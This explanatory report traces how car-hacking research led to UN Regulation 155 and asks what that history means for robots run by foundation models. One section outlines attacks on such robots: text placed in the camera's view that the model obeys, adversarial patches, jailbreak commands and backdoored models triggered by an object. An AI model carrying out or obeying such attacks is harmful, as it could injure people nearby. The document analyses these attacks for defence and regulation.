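# Lessons from vehicle cybersecurity regulation for robots driven by foundation models

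## What do type approval, a cybersecurity management system and a perception-level attack mean?

Vehicle cybersecurity regulation aims to protect vehicles against attacks on their computers. The main international rule is UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), which makes government approval of a vehicle type depend on how the manufacturer manages cyber risks. In the EU, it has applied to new types of car, van, lorry and bus since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency.

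Robots that run on large AI models pose a similar problem, because an attacker who misdirects one can cause physical harm. A less familiar weakness is that someone can steer such a robot by changing what its camera sees, without touching its computers. Whether a regime built for cars could cover such an attack depends on what the regime checks and on how the robot turns images into movement.

### A car as a network of computers

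A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which run the engine, brakes, airbags and much else. Manufacturers began fitting them in the 1970s and at first connected them with separate wires, which became unwieldy as the units multiplied. In 1986 the German supplier Bosch released the Controller Area Network (CAN), a standard that lets all the units share one pair of wires. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of four decades of research on CAN security, that CAN is now in every vehicle.

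Every unit on a CAN network receives every message. Each message carries an identifying number, which the units use to pick out the messages they need. If two units transmit at once, the message with the lower number goes first. *GUARD-CAN* (2025) notes that the standard provides no message authentication or encryption. A brake controller therefore acts on a correctly formed message without proof of which unit sent it.

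This was a sensible design for a closed network, because in 1986 an attacker would have needed to reach the wires. Cars have since gained Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and mobile data connections, and an attacker who takes over one connected unit from outside can send messages that the other units will accept.

Security engineers distinguish a vulnerability from an exploit. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a weakness "that can be exploited by one or more threats". An exploit is a working method, often a piece of code, for using that weakness to take control or cause damage. A car can have a vulnerability for years without consequence until somebody finds an exploit for it. A software update that removes the vulnerability makes the exploit useless.

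Serag and colleagues analysed 150 papers and concluded that most of the root causes of these problems are common to any network in which many units share one channel, or to vehicle systems in general. Three newer in-vehicle standards do not remove these causes, so a regulator would have gained little by simply banning CAN.

### Approval before sale, or a declaration by the manufacturer

Type approval is one of two ways governments make manufacturers follow vehicle rules. The manufacturer submits a design to a state body, the approval authority, before selling it. A test organisation called a technical service often assesses the design for the authority. If the design meets the rules, the authority issues a certificate that covers every unit of that type, so it doesn't inspect most of the cars it allows on the road. For cybersecurity, UNECE treats vehicles as one type if they share the manufacturer's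 designation and the essentials of their electronic architecture and external interfaces.

The United States uses self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal safety standards, the first of which date from 1967, but it does not approve vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own products comply, and the law requires them to take "reasonable care" when they do, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025). The agency checks compliance afterwards, through a testing programme it has run since 1968, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of its enforcement office. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must tell the agency and the owners and provide a remedy. Failing to give notice can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,168 per violation.

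Under self-certification, a manufacturer can certify only against a standard that exists, which leaves a gap for any new kind of risk. When asked about aftermarket seat covers, for example, NHTSA replied that no standard applied to them directly, so they needed no certification. Manufacturers still had a general duty to keep products free of safety defects. Type approval requires an official check before sale, but the authority has to know in advance what to look for, and security flaws often come to light later.

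### The 1958 Agreement and WP.29

Repeating type approval in every country would hinder the trade in cars, so the 1958 Agreement, a treaty signed in Geneva in March of that year, lets an approval from one country count in others. *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), UNECE's guide to the system, explains that each party chooses which of the annexed UN Regulations to apply and must then accept approvals that any other party grants under the same regulation. An approval under R155 granted in Germany is therefore valid in every other country that applies R155. The vehicle carries a mark with the letter E in a circle and the number of the approving country, such as 1 for Germany or 2 for France.

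The agreement had 62 parties in March 2026, according to *1958 Agreement* (2026), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle-rule documents. Australia is a party but issues no approvals, and the treaty recognises self-certification as an alternative.

The regulations come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually known by its old working-party number, WP.29. It meets three times a year. Any UN member state can take part, and manufacturers' associations and other non-governmental organisations attend as advisers. Six specialist groups draft the regulations, including GRVA, the group for automated and connected vehicles. A new regulation needs the votes of four-fifths of the parties present and voting. The parties then have six months to object. If more than a fifth object, the regulation fails for everyone. Otherwise, it enters into force for all parties except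 those that objected. By March 2026, UN Regulations were numbered up to 183, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026).

The United States, Canada and China work with WP.29 through a parallel 1998 agreement. Its parties agree on global technical regulations by consensus, and each country then passes them into national law by its own procedure. This is slower and looser than the process under the 1958 agreement, but it lets countries with different certification systems use the same technical content.

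### A limit to meet, or a system to audit

Most vehicle rules set a limit and describe a test. For example, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the braking rule for passenger cars, includes a test in which the car brakes from 100 km/h with the engine disconnected. It must stop within 0.1*v* + 0.0060*v*² metres, where *v* is the starting speed in km/h, so the limit is 70 metres. GlobalAutoRegs reproduces this formula in a comparison of braking rules. Any competent laboratory can run the test and get much the same result.

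Nobody has a formula for resistance to hacking like the one for stopping distance, which depends on unchanging physics, because attackers look for whatever the last test left out. Much of R155 therefore concerns the manufacturer's organisation. The company must have a cybersecurity management system (CSMS), the set of processes it uses to find, treat and monitor cyber risks over a vehicle's life. One central process is a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which lists possible attacks and rates each by how feasible it is and how much harm it could do.

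An authority has to audit such a system to check it. VCA describes R155 as "audit based" and as needing a very different approach from conventional regulations. VCA staff assess the manufacturer's management system and interview the people involved. The resulting certificate lasts three years at most. R155 also adds tests on an actual vehicle, but these are meant to verify that the manufacturer has put in place the measures it documented.

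A car that passes the braking test can stop in 70 metres. A manufacturer that passes the audit has shown that it looks for risks and deals with those it finds, which gives less assurance about any particular attack. If the manufacturer overlooks a threat, there may be no defence against it and no test that would reveal the oversight.

Vehicle regulators have nonetheless moved further in this direction. In March 2026 the parties to the 1958 Agreement voted 35 to none to require technical services that audit management systems to meet an international standard for auditors. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the stated reason was that UN Regulations "increasingly contain process-audit-related provisions". In June 2026 WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. These require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems throughout the driving system's life, according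 to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The drafters relied more on the safety management system, in-service monitoring and a safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### From a camera image to a movement

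Suppose a worker in a storeroom tells a robot arm with a camera to put a box on a shelf. Older robots would need an engineer to program the task, or at least to describe the box and the shelf mathematically. Newer ones use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

In one common design, the foundation model that does the planning is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Given the camera image and the worker's sentence, it might write a plan: grasp the box, lift it, place it on the empty shelf. A separate component turns each step into an action, another works out motion commands that the arm can physically carry out, and the motors execute them. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security and privacy in robots of this kind, describes this chain and notes that a vision-language-action model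 (VLA) handles both the planning and the choice of actions. A VLA goes directly from camera images and an instruction to robot movements, often with no written plan.

Inside a VLA, the box and the shelf pass through several stages:

1. A vision encoder divides the camera image into small patches and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the model can process. *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes this step.
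2. A language-model core processes the image tokens together with the words of the instruction and the robot's own state, such as the angles of its joints.
3. An action stage converts the result into a short run of future movements, or action chunk. A typical chunk holds 10 to 50 actions, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026).
4. The robot's control system computes the joint movements that will bring the gripper to the specified positions, as *MANGO* (2026) explains, and the arm moves.
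5. The camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, represents a vision-language-action model as a policy π(*A* | *I*, *ℓ*, *q*). The policy gives the probability of each possible chunk of actions *A*, given the images *I*, the instruction *ℓ* and the state of the robot's body *q*. Producing actions in chunks lets a model that computes a few times a second control an arm that needs tens of commands a second.

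In the formula, the instruction *ℓ* stays fixed for the whole task and *q* describes only the robot itself, so everything the model learns about the box, the shelf and anyone standing nearby comes from the camera image *I*. Most VLAs also use only the current moment's input, so they can't compare the shelf with an earlier view of it. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, even without an attacker.

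### Three ways to make the robot misbehave

An attacker who wants the box to end up on the floor could use a stolen password or a flaw in the network software to break into the robot and send it movement commands, which the arm carries out regardless of the model's output. This is the attack most similar to hacking a car. Tampering with the model before delivery also counts as breaking in, even if the hidden behaviour starts only when a certain object comes into view, because it alters the robot's software. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 published attacks, likewise classifies an attack by the first boundary it crosses.

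Alternatively, the attacker could speak or type a harmful command through the robot's ordinary interface, perhaps worded to get round the model's refusals, a technique known as jailbreaking. This leaves the software intact, but the attacker needs access to that interface. Liu and colleagues point out that even if the model accepts the command, the planner must produce a matching plan and the robot must be physically able to carry it out, so counting the times a model fails to refuse overstates the danger.

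The attacker could also change the storeroom instead of the robot or its instructions. This is a perception-level attack, which changes what the robot senses but not its software, network or credentials. In a visual prompt injection, the attacker places text in the scene, say on a sheet of paper by the shelf, and the model treats it as an instruction. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes the vision model to make a mistake, for instance about where the shelf is.

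Liu and colleagues rightly put scene text and patches in separate categories. When a robot obeys a sign, its camera has worked and the model has read the words correctly, but the model wrongly treats them as a command. A patch corrupts the observation itself, so better vision would help against it but might not help against the sign. Both attacks require the attacker to put something in the camera's view.

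A perception-level attack requires no break-in, because a camera records whatever is in front of it, and in a storeroom, a street or a hospital corridor many people can put something there. The usual safeguards would detect nothing wrong. Encryption and authentication can correctly confirm that the image came from the robot's own camera. The software is the version the manufacturer shipped, and the instruction is the one the worker gave. The command for the wrong movement then reaches the motors by the usual path.

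A perception-level attack resembles an attack on CAN in that the machine acts on input whose origin it has not established. However, engineers can add authentication to messages between control units, but not to the appearance of a shelf. There may also be no faulty line of code for an update to correct, since the weakness may lie in what the model has learned. The attack is difficult in practice too, because a printed pattern has to work across changes of angle, distance and light while the robot moves. Liu and colleagues judge the real-world evidence for attacks on the sensor input to be weaker than the digital evidence.

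## How did researchers show that cars could be hacked?

Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, said in 2020 that until 2010 no carmaker had treated computer security as critical, and neither had the US Department of Transportation (UC San Diego, *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award*). Savage and Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington began discussing the risks after seeing an advertisement for OnStar, the system that connects General Motors (GM) cars to a call centre over the mobile phone network. They assembled a team, bought two cars and looked for ways to attack them.

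### Control from inside the car

Karl Koscher and colleagues presented their first results at a security conference in May 2010, according to the University of Washington's paper announcement, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010). They connected to the car through its diagnostic port, a socket under the steering wheel that US law requires for emissions testing. The port gave them access to the car's internal network, the CAN bus, which did not authenticate messages. They could apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did, stop the engine, and falsify the speedometer reading.

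The researchers contacted the industry before publishing and did not name the car. In a UC San Diego press release, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), they told owners not to be overly concerned, because such an attack took considerable skill and they knew of nobody who was targeting cars. But they wanted the industry to treat the work as a warning.

Critics replied that an attacker would first need to get into the car to connect anything, and that someone with that access could simply cut the brake lines. They did not dispute the technical finding, but doubted that anyone would be in a position to use it. A sceptic could raise a similar objection about a robot that obeys a written sign, since a person close enough to put up the sign may be close enough to damage the robot by hand.

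### Reaching the car from outside

The team accepted the criticism as "justifiable" and set out to answer it. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues examined whether an attacker could take over a car without plugging anything into it. They studied a moderately priced saloon with fewer than 30 control units, and used two equivalent cars to make sure the results did not depend on a quirk of one. The manufacturer had produced between 100,000 and 200,000 of this model in a year.

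They found ways in through the media player, the tool that mechanics use to diagnose faults, the Bluetooth connection and the mobile phone link. Every attack they demonstrated gave them complete control of the car's computer systems. The table lists their ratings of the main variants.

| Way in | Would the driver or mechanic notice? | Potential scale | Effort to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media player, through a music file on a CD | Yes, because the CD seems to malfunction | Medium | Medium to high |
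| Mechanic's diagnostic tool | No | Could spread from one tool to the next | Low |
| Bluetooth, through the driver's own phone | No | Large | Low to medium |
| Mobile phone link | No | Large | Medium to high |

The manufacturer had put critical and less critical units on separate networks, but a few units connected to both and could pass messages between them, so an attacker who took over the music player could reach the brakes. In 2010 the researchers assumed that carmakers separated the networks for security, but industry experts later told them that the reasons had more often been bandwidth and ease of integration.

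Attacks over the mobile phone link were the most direct answer to the critics, because they worked at any distance. In one test, two cars more than 1,000 miles apart responded to the same command at the same moment, though for safety the command only made their audio systems chime. In another, the researchers remotely unlocked a car, started it and disabled its anti-theft protection, and an accomplice then drove it forwards and backwards. They also tracked a car's location and recorded conversations inside it. An attacker using this link could reach many cars at once, without having to visit each one as someone cutting brake lines would.

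Checkoway and colleagues tested only one car model and could not tell how many others shared its flaws. They knew of no real attacks. They described scenarios of mass sabotage as highly speculative and considered theft and eavesdropping more likely motives.

### Why the industry produced such flaws

Checkoway and colleagues recommended remedies that included checking incoming data, refusing unsolicited connections and authenticating software updates. They said none of this was new, so they asked why carmakers had not done it already.

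Cars were vulnerable partly because they had long been closed to outsiders and had never faced this kind of attacker. The researchers compared them to personal computers in the early 1990s, when connecting to the internet exposed existing weaknesses.

The other reason was how carmakers bought software. Nearly all the flaws lay where code from one organisation met code from another. In the phone link, for example, the flaw was in the code that connected a supplier's finished software modem to the rest of the system. The programmers of that connecting code did not seem to have fully understood the supplier's assumptions, and the team found no flaw in the modem itself. The Bluetooth flaw had a similar origin. The media player could also be reprogrammed from a CD, apparently through a leftover function that the manufacturer did not know about.

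Carmakers ordered software much as they ordered mechanical parts, by writing a specification and contracting for the finished component. Each supplier tested its own part against the specification. Suppliers often kept the source code to themselves because it gave them an advantage over the manufacturer, so the manufacturer had to assemble components it could not inspect. Savage made this point again in 2016, when he told a security conference that nobody in the world had access to all of a car's source code, according to The Register's *Stop the music! Booby-trapped song carjacked vehicles* (2016).

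This explanation was based on one model of car and the team's dealings with the industry, but later interviews support it. For *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 32 carmakers, suppliers, security firms and experts. The challenge they cited most often was poor transparency, communication and collaboration in the supply chain (15 of 32), followed by the cost of protection (13). GAO cautions that these views cannot be generalised to the whole industry. Interviewees also said that many protections, including message authentication, cannot be added to existing cars and must be included during the design process, which takes about five years.

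If Checkoway and colleagues were right, a car can be vulnerable even when every component passes its own tests. That is a reason to examine how a manufacturer manages its suppliers as well as the cars it sells. A robot maker that buys a foundation model from another company has a similar problem, since it may know little about how the model behaves beyond its specification.

### General Motors takes nearly five years

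The car was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, made by GM. The magazine Wired reconstructed GM's response in September 2015, after interviewing the company and the researchers. The team had told GM and NHTSA about the problem in the spring of 2010, but no recall followed.

GM corrected the flaws in later versions of OnStar, but Checkoway estimated that several million cars with the older version probably remained on the road. In 2011 GM had the mobile operator Verizon block connections from these cars to any computer that was not GM's. The researchers soon found that the block failed about once every 10 or 12 times they restarted the car. GM adjusted the block, but the team still demonstrated the attack for a television documentary in 2012 and another programme in late 2014.

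GM sent a software update to the cars over the mobile network between November 2014 and early 2015. The update therefore began at least four and a half years after the first warning and finished just under five years after it. Other accounts, such as the University of Washington's *UW CSE's and UCSD's original car hack "far ahead of its time"* (2015) and Fortune (2016), give "five years", but they take the figure from the same Wired article and so don't confirm it independently. The dates of the update, however, come from GM, which did not dispute that it had been slow.

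GM's head of product cybersecurity, Jeff Massimilla, told Wired that in 2010 the organisation "was not structured optimally" to deal with the problem. GM also had to find a way to update the system remotely, which its engineers had not designed it to allow. The researchers had believed that every car would need to go to a dealer for the update. They blamed the whole industry's lack of preparation more than negligence by GM. A 2014 report by US senators supports that view. It found that only two of 16 carmakers could detect and respond to a hacking attack, according to Claims Journal (2015).

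The private warning changed how GM handled security, even while its older cars stayed vulnerable. By 2016 GM had about 100 engineers working on vehicle security, Savage told The Register. When a researcher found a flaw in GM's OnStar phone app in July 2015, the company fixed it within two days. Savage has seen no evidence that anyone else discovered the Impala attack during those five years, although he concedes that government hackers could have used it without leaving a trace.

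### From the Prius to the Jeep Cherokee

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers working outside universities, took a more public approach. In 2012 they received a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to make car security research easier for newcomers. They demonstrated attacks on a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius, and published their tools and the messages they used. They also controlled the steering, which the Impala team could not do. Newer cars could park themselves, so their steering had to accept commands from a computer.

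This work assumed that an attacker already had access to the car's network, and manufacturers objected to that assumption, as they had before. Toyota said that it, like the rest of the industry, focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the car, and that it considered its systems "robust and secure". The 2011 results had already demonstrated a wireless attack but did not name the car. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) cites replies like Toyota's as a reason for attempting a remote attack.

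The researchers first compared the designs of a large number of vehicles and picked three that looked especially exposed, including the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Its radio had a mobile connection and was attached to both the car's internal networks. After further steps to get from the radio to those networks, they could affect the engine, brakes and steering of an unmodified Jeep anywhere in the United States. When the Jeep's brake controller received contradictory commands, it switched off automatic collision prevention, whereas the Prius had obeyed the false commands. The researchers could work around such safeguards, but only at low speeds.

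According to Design News, the Wired reporter Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep on a motorway in Missouri for the public demonstration while Miller and Valasek controlled it from a laptop 10 miles away. They operated the radio, air conditioning and windscreen wipers, then disabled the accelerator. Later they disabled the brakes and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. A commentator in Fortune (2015) asked why they had not used an empty car park or a test track and accused them of endangering other road users, but agreed that connected cars were badly protected.

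### What Fiat Chrysler knew, and when

The Jeep's manufacturer had known about the weakness for longer than the researchers had. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, set out its own chronology for NHTSA, and Valasek and Miller published theirs. Together with a notice from NHTSA, they give this sequence:

- **January 2014:** An outside firm's security test reveals that the radio accepts commands from unauthenticated sources. The supplier, Harman, starts work on a fix.
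- **July 2014:** Fiat Chrysler begins to build improved software into new 2015 models. Cars already on the road do not get it.
- **October 2014:** Miller and Valasek report a vulnerable service in the radio.
- **March 2015:** They tell the company that they can send commands of their choice to the car's internal network, and that they will present the work at conferences in August.
- **May 2015:** They add that the attack works over the mobile network.
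- **15 July 2015:** Fiat Chrysler informs NHTSA that it plans to issue a service bulletin and write to customers. It releases the update the next day.
- **20 July 2015:** NHTSA receives the researchers' report.
- **21 July 2015:** Wired publishes its article. On the same day, NHTSA asks for a safety recall.
- **23 July 2015:** Fiat Chrysler submits the recall to NHTSA, and announces it publicly the following day.

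So the company had waited 18 months to tell the regulator. US law requires manufacturers to report a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety within five days of discovering it, but Fiat Chrysler maintained that this was not a safety defect. A spokesman told Claims Journal that the precise method had been unknown until July, which seems inconsistent with the researchers' record of what they disclosed in March and May. According to Fortune (2015), the first notice to owners, a week before the recall, offered a security update but did not mention that anyone had taken control of a Jeep.

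The recall, number 15V-461, covered 1,416,376 vehicles, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015). Claims Journal describes it as the first recall prompted by cybersecurity concerns. Fiat Chrysler mailed each owner a USB drive with the new software, which owners could install themselves or have a dealer install. By late October 2015 the company had repaired about 38% of the vehicles. The figure reached 80% by July 2016 and almost 99% a year later, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016, 2017).

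The mobile operator, Sprint, blocked the connection across its network within days of the Wired article. This protected owners against the most serious form of the attack, because an attacker now had to be near the car. GM had tried the same kind of measure in 2011 without full success.

Fiat Chrysler agreed to a $105 million penalty in the same few days, but over earlier recalls rather than the hack. There were 23 of these recalls, covering more than 11 million vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT announces Fiat Chrysler enforcement action* (2015). NHTSA had held a public hearing about them on 2 July, almost three weeks before the Wired article. This may have made the company less inclined to resist another recall, though this is conjecture.

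### Why a company moved in 2015

The attack had not changed enough to explain the difference. By 2011, the Impala team had taken over a car through its mobile connection and done almost everything Miller and Valasek did later, except steer it. No one had been hurt either. Fiat Chrysler knew of no attacks outside research, and the people GAO interviewed had not heard of any.

Miller and Valasek deliberately sought more publicity than the academics had. Miller told Wired that they chose "this big to-do" because the academics' quieter work had not had the impact they wanted. They named the car model, filmed a frightened reporter in the car and set a date for releasing details. The timing of Fiat Chrysler's response supports Miller's view that publicity mattered. The company had known of the weakness since January 2014, but by its own account it contacted NHTSA after learning that the researchers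 were going to publicise it.

NHTSA also responded differently in the two cases. In 2010 it knew about the Impala and did not obtain a recall, but in 2015 it asked Fiat Chrysler for a recall six days after the company first briefed it. Between those years, according to GAO, the agency had started research on vehicle cybersecurity. The 2015 recall request came on the day of the Wired article, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the regulator from that of the press.

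Finally, Fiat Chrysler had a fix ready, which its supplier had been working on for 18 months and owners could install from a USB drive. GM had nothing comparable in 2010. Savage argues that publicity then might have done more harm than good, because attackers could have rebuilt the method while GM had no way to protect drivers. With only two cases, involving different companies, nobody can say how GM would have responded to a public demonstration.

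Savage attributes the change in the rest of the industry to money. He told The Register that the recall cost about a quarter of a billion dollars, and that the prospect of such a bill because two men wanted to give a talk "woke everyone up". His estimate works out at nearly $180 a vehicle, which seems high for a recall carried out largely by post. He also changed his mind about secrecy. In August 2015 his group revealed flaws in a device that insurers' customers plug into their dashboards, and this time it named every company involved. He told Wired that carmakers could no longer claim ignorance, so protecting cars had become "more a question of resources and will".

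The recall did not settle whether a security flaw legally counts as a safety defect. FCA US announced in its *Statement* (2015) that "No defect has been found" and that it was acting out of caution. But in *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to some Jeep owners, the company wrote that it had decided that a safety defect existed. NHTSA was still preparing guidance on the question in March 2016.

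## How did the demonstrations lead to a binding rule, and how long did it take?

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted R155 on 24 June 2020, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The regulation applies to every manufacturer and came almost five years after the Jeep recall, which fixed one flaw in one company's cars. It came ten years after the Impala paper, and drafting it took about three and a half of those years.

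### From discussion papers to a guideline

In November 2014 WP.29 endorsed the outline of a new group on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Proposal for Terms of Reference of ITS/Automated Driving Informal Working Group* (2014). The group's most urgent job was to define the levels of automation, and it took up security a year later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information communication security related to automated driving* lists papers on security from Germany, Japan and the Dutch vehicle authority for the group's meeting in Geneva on 11 November 2015. Germany's paper included a preliminary draft of a guideline, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity and data protection discussion paper*.

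Germany and Japan revised the draft during 2016. Carmakers, the motorists' federation FIA and the UK sent comments, and in November the group agreed on a compromise text, according to GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29 adopted the guideline in March 2017 without objections or abstentions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a Recommendation on Cyber Security*, 2018). The guideline became an annex to a UN resolution on vehicle construction, so manufacturers did not have to follow it.

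François Guichard, a UN official who worked for WP.29, summarised the guideline at a workshop that August. Under the guideline, cars should prevent and detect manipulation, warn the driver of an attack and update their software securely, and independent, authorised auditors should be able to verify all this (Guichard, 2017, *Security Aspects of Intelligent Vehicle System*). The UN's work therefore included audits before anyone had drafted a binding text.

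### A task force and its first draft

While WP.29 was still considering the guideline, a task force began work on the requirements that would follow it. The task force first met on 21 December 2016, according to *Overview of the UN Task Force on Cyber Security and OTA Issues* (Shields, 2017). OTA means "over the air" and refers to software updates sent wirelessly. Darren Handley of the UK's Department for Transport and Tetsuya Niikuni of a Japanese government vehicle institute co-chaired the task force. Sixteen countries took part, including the US and China, along with the European Commission and eight organisations. The group met about every two months, and by August 2017 it had identified the main threats and was working on 18 countermeasures.

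The task force had a draft regulation on 8 February 2018, less than 14 months after its first session. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters borrowed the format of an existing type-approval rule, UN Regulation No. 133 on recyclability, but the contents were less familiar. Handley writes in *Cyber Security and the work of a UNECE task force* that approval would rest on "a subjective assessment by an authority". Manufacturers would have to explain how someone might attack their vehicles and what they had done about it.

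In September 2018 the task force presented its work to GRVA, the WP.29 group for automated and connected vehicles. Niikuni warned that such new methods would probably need checking before adoption, and GRVA asked for a plan to check them. When GRVA met again in early 2019, Japan urged it to adopt the text at that session, but GRVA declined and told the task force to carry out a trial.

### Trying out the draft

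The trial tested whether the draft was robust enough to use. Manufacturers responsible for 70% of global vehicle sales took part, including North American companies. In September 2019 the British co-chair told GRVA that the draft "worked and provided value". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the task force used what it had learned to improve the draft and to write an interpretation document, which explains how to apply the rule.

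The details were still changing two months later. In a talk about the negotiations, *WP２９における自動車セキュリティ基準の議論の現状*, Niikuni (2019) described a first version that would leave out the provisions on managing the supply chain. The text that WP.29 adopted does require manufacturers to identify and manage risks from suppliers, where Checkoway and colleagues had found most of the Impala's flaws.

Niikuni expected GRVA to agree in February 2020 and WP.29 in June, and called November 2020 the latest acceptable date. The task force issued its final text on 3 February, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Task Force on Cybersecurity and Software Updates*. Guichard's *Status report on WP.29 activities related to Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2020) describes "fine tuning" still going on a month later, but WP.29 kept to the June date. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to *Three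 landmark UN vehicle regulations enter into force* by CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers.

### When the rule reached new cars

Once R155 entered into force, authorities could grant approvals under it, but each country decided when to require them. The EU required them from 6 July 2022 for new types and from 7 July 2024 for existing types, meaning models already on sale. According to VCA, small-series manufacturers had until July 2026 for their existing types, so the requirement covered all new vehicles from July 2024 only in the mass market. Japan and South Korea had also announced plans to adopt the rule, according to Maéva EB in *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity and Software Updates for Connected Vehicles*.

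R155 sets a similar date, 1 July 2024, for a different purpose. A manufacturer normally needs a certified cybersecurity management system (CSMS) that covers the type it wants approved. For types first approved before that date, UNECE allows an exception if the manufacturer can show that it could not have developed the type under such a system. The manufacturer must then show that it adequately considered cybersecurity during development. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 clarified in a 2022 supplement that the exception also covers later extensions of those approvals.

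The exception makes sense because a car takes about five years to design, so a model launched in July 2022 would have been in development since mid-2017, before the task force had a draft. But it also allows a car built today to have R155 approval even if its manufacturer designed it before setting up a CSMS.

### Motorcycles come later

Motorcycle makers obtained a much longer delay. Their international association, IMMA, asked in March 2018 for more time on wireless updates. In early 2019 it proposed that the cybersecurity draft exclude Category L, the UN category for two- and three-wheelers and light four-wheelers. Later that year GRVA received a proposal to remove Category L temporarily, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Within Category L, the 2020 regulation covered only light four-wheelers that can drive themselves under some conditions.

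In March 2024 the Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research (IGARR) reported that the UN working party had examined whether R155's requirements suited motorcycles, scooters and electric bicycles faster than 25 km/h, and had agreed to extend the regulation to them (*UNECE*, 2024). The change took effect on 10 January 2025 as the third supplement to R155. For Category L, which includes these vehicles, the exception for types that could not be developed under a cybersecurity management system (CSMS) runs until 1 July 2029.

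Under the EU's own timetable, new types of motorcycle must comply from 11 December 2027 and existing types from 11 June 2029, according to ACEM, the European motorcycle makers' association. The EU chose the first date to match its general cybersecurity law for digital products, as explained in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1455* (2025). The same act exempts certain powered cycles with pedals. These make up about 3% of most bicycle manufacturers' products, and the general law already covers the other 97%, so the Commission did not want to make manufacturers meet a second set of requirements for so few products.

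### Counting the years

How long this took depends on the starting point. The table counts whole calendar months. For example, May 2010 to June 2020 is (2020 − 2010) × 12 + (6 − 5) = 121 months, or 10 years and 1 month.

| Milestone | From the Impala paper (May 2010) | From the Jeep demonstration (July 2015) | From the first task force session (December 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN guideline (March 2017) | 6 years 10 months | 1 year 8 months | 3 months |
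| R155 adopted (June 2020) | 10 years 1 month | 4 years 11 months | 3 years 6 months |
| R155 in force (January 2021) | 10 years 8 months | 5 years 6 months | 4 years 1 month |
| EU: new types (July 2022) | 12 years 2 months | 7 years | 5 years 7 months |
| EU: existing types (July 2024) | 14 years 2 months | 9 years | 7 years 7 months |

It took 14 years and 2 months from the Impala paper until the regulation applied to existing vehicle types in the EU. The task force first met 6 years and 7 months after the paper. It and WP.29 then took 3 years and 6 months to produce the regulation, and manufacturers had another 4 years and 1 month before it applied to everything they mass-produced. An earlier start could therefore have saved more time than faster drafting. For existing types of motorcycle in the EU, the total will be 19 years and 1 month.

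Drivers wait even longer for protection than these figures show, because the rule applies to new vehicles and old ones remain in use. In a 2017 talk, Guichard put the life of a car's electronics at roughly 15 years, or 8,000 hours of use. On that basis, a car that left the factory in June 2024 without R155 approval could still be on the road in 2039, 29 years after the Impala paper. Its software may change little in that time. Guichard compared a smartphone that received about 30 software updates before losing support in 2016 with a car that had received one.

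### Why the drafting was fairly quick

The task force could rely on the 1958 Agreement, which already provided a voting procedure, approval authorities and mutual recognition, so a single vote could produce a rule for dozens of countries. R155 entered into force seven months after the June 2020 vote, and the treaty's objection period accounted for most of that time. The advantage of an existing treaty is hard to copy for robots, which have no comparable treaty with approval authorities ready to apply a new rule.

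The industry took part from the beginning. OICA, the carmakers' international organisation, commented on the task force's mandate before the group first met, and with CLEPA it submitted tables of threats and countermeasures in 2017. The group's secretary came from Hyundai and represented OICA, according to Niikuni. This involvement gave the drafters access to people who knew how carmakers and their suppliers work. It also gave the companies that the rule would bind a say in drafting it, which OICA used to question whether the rule should cover a car's whole life.

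Meanwhile, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE, an association of vehicle engineers, were developing a technical standard on the same subject, ISO/SAE 21434. According to UNECE documents, ISO and OICA told the UN group about the project in September 2016. The task force received an overview in May 2017, and in January 2020 ISO experts checked the draft regulation for consistency with the standard. The regulation could stay general about methods because manufacturers could work from the more detailed standard. VCA says that the requirements of the regulation and the standard "can be closely mapped".

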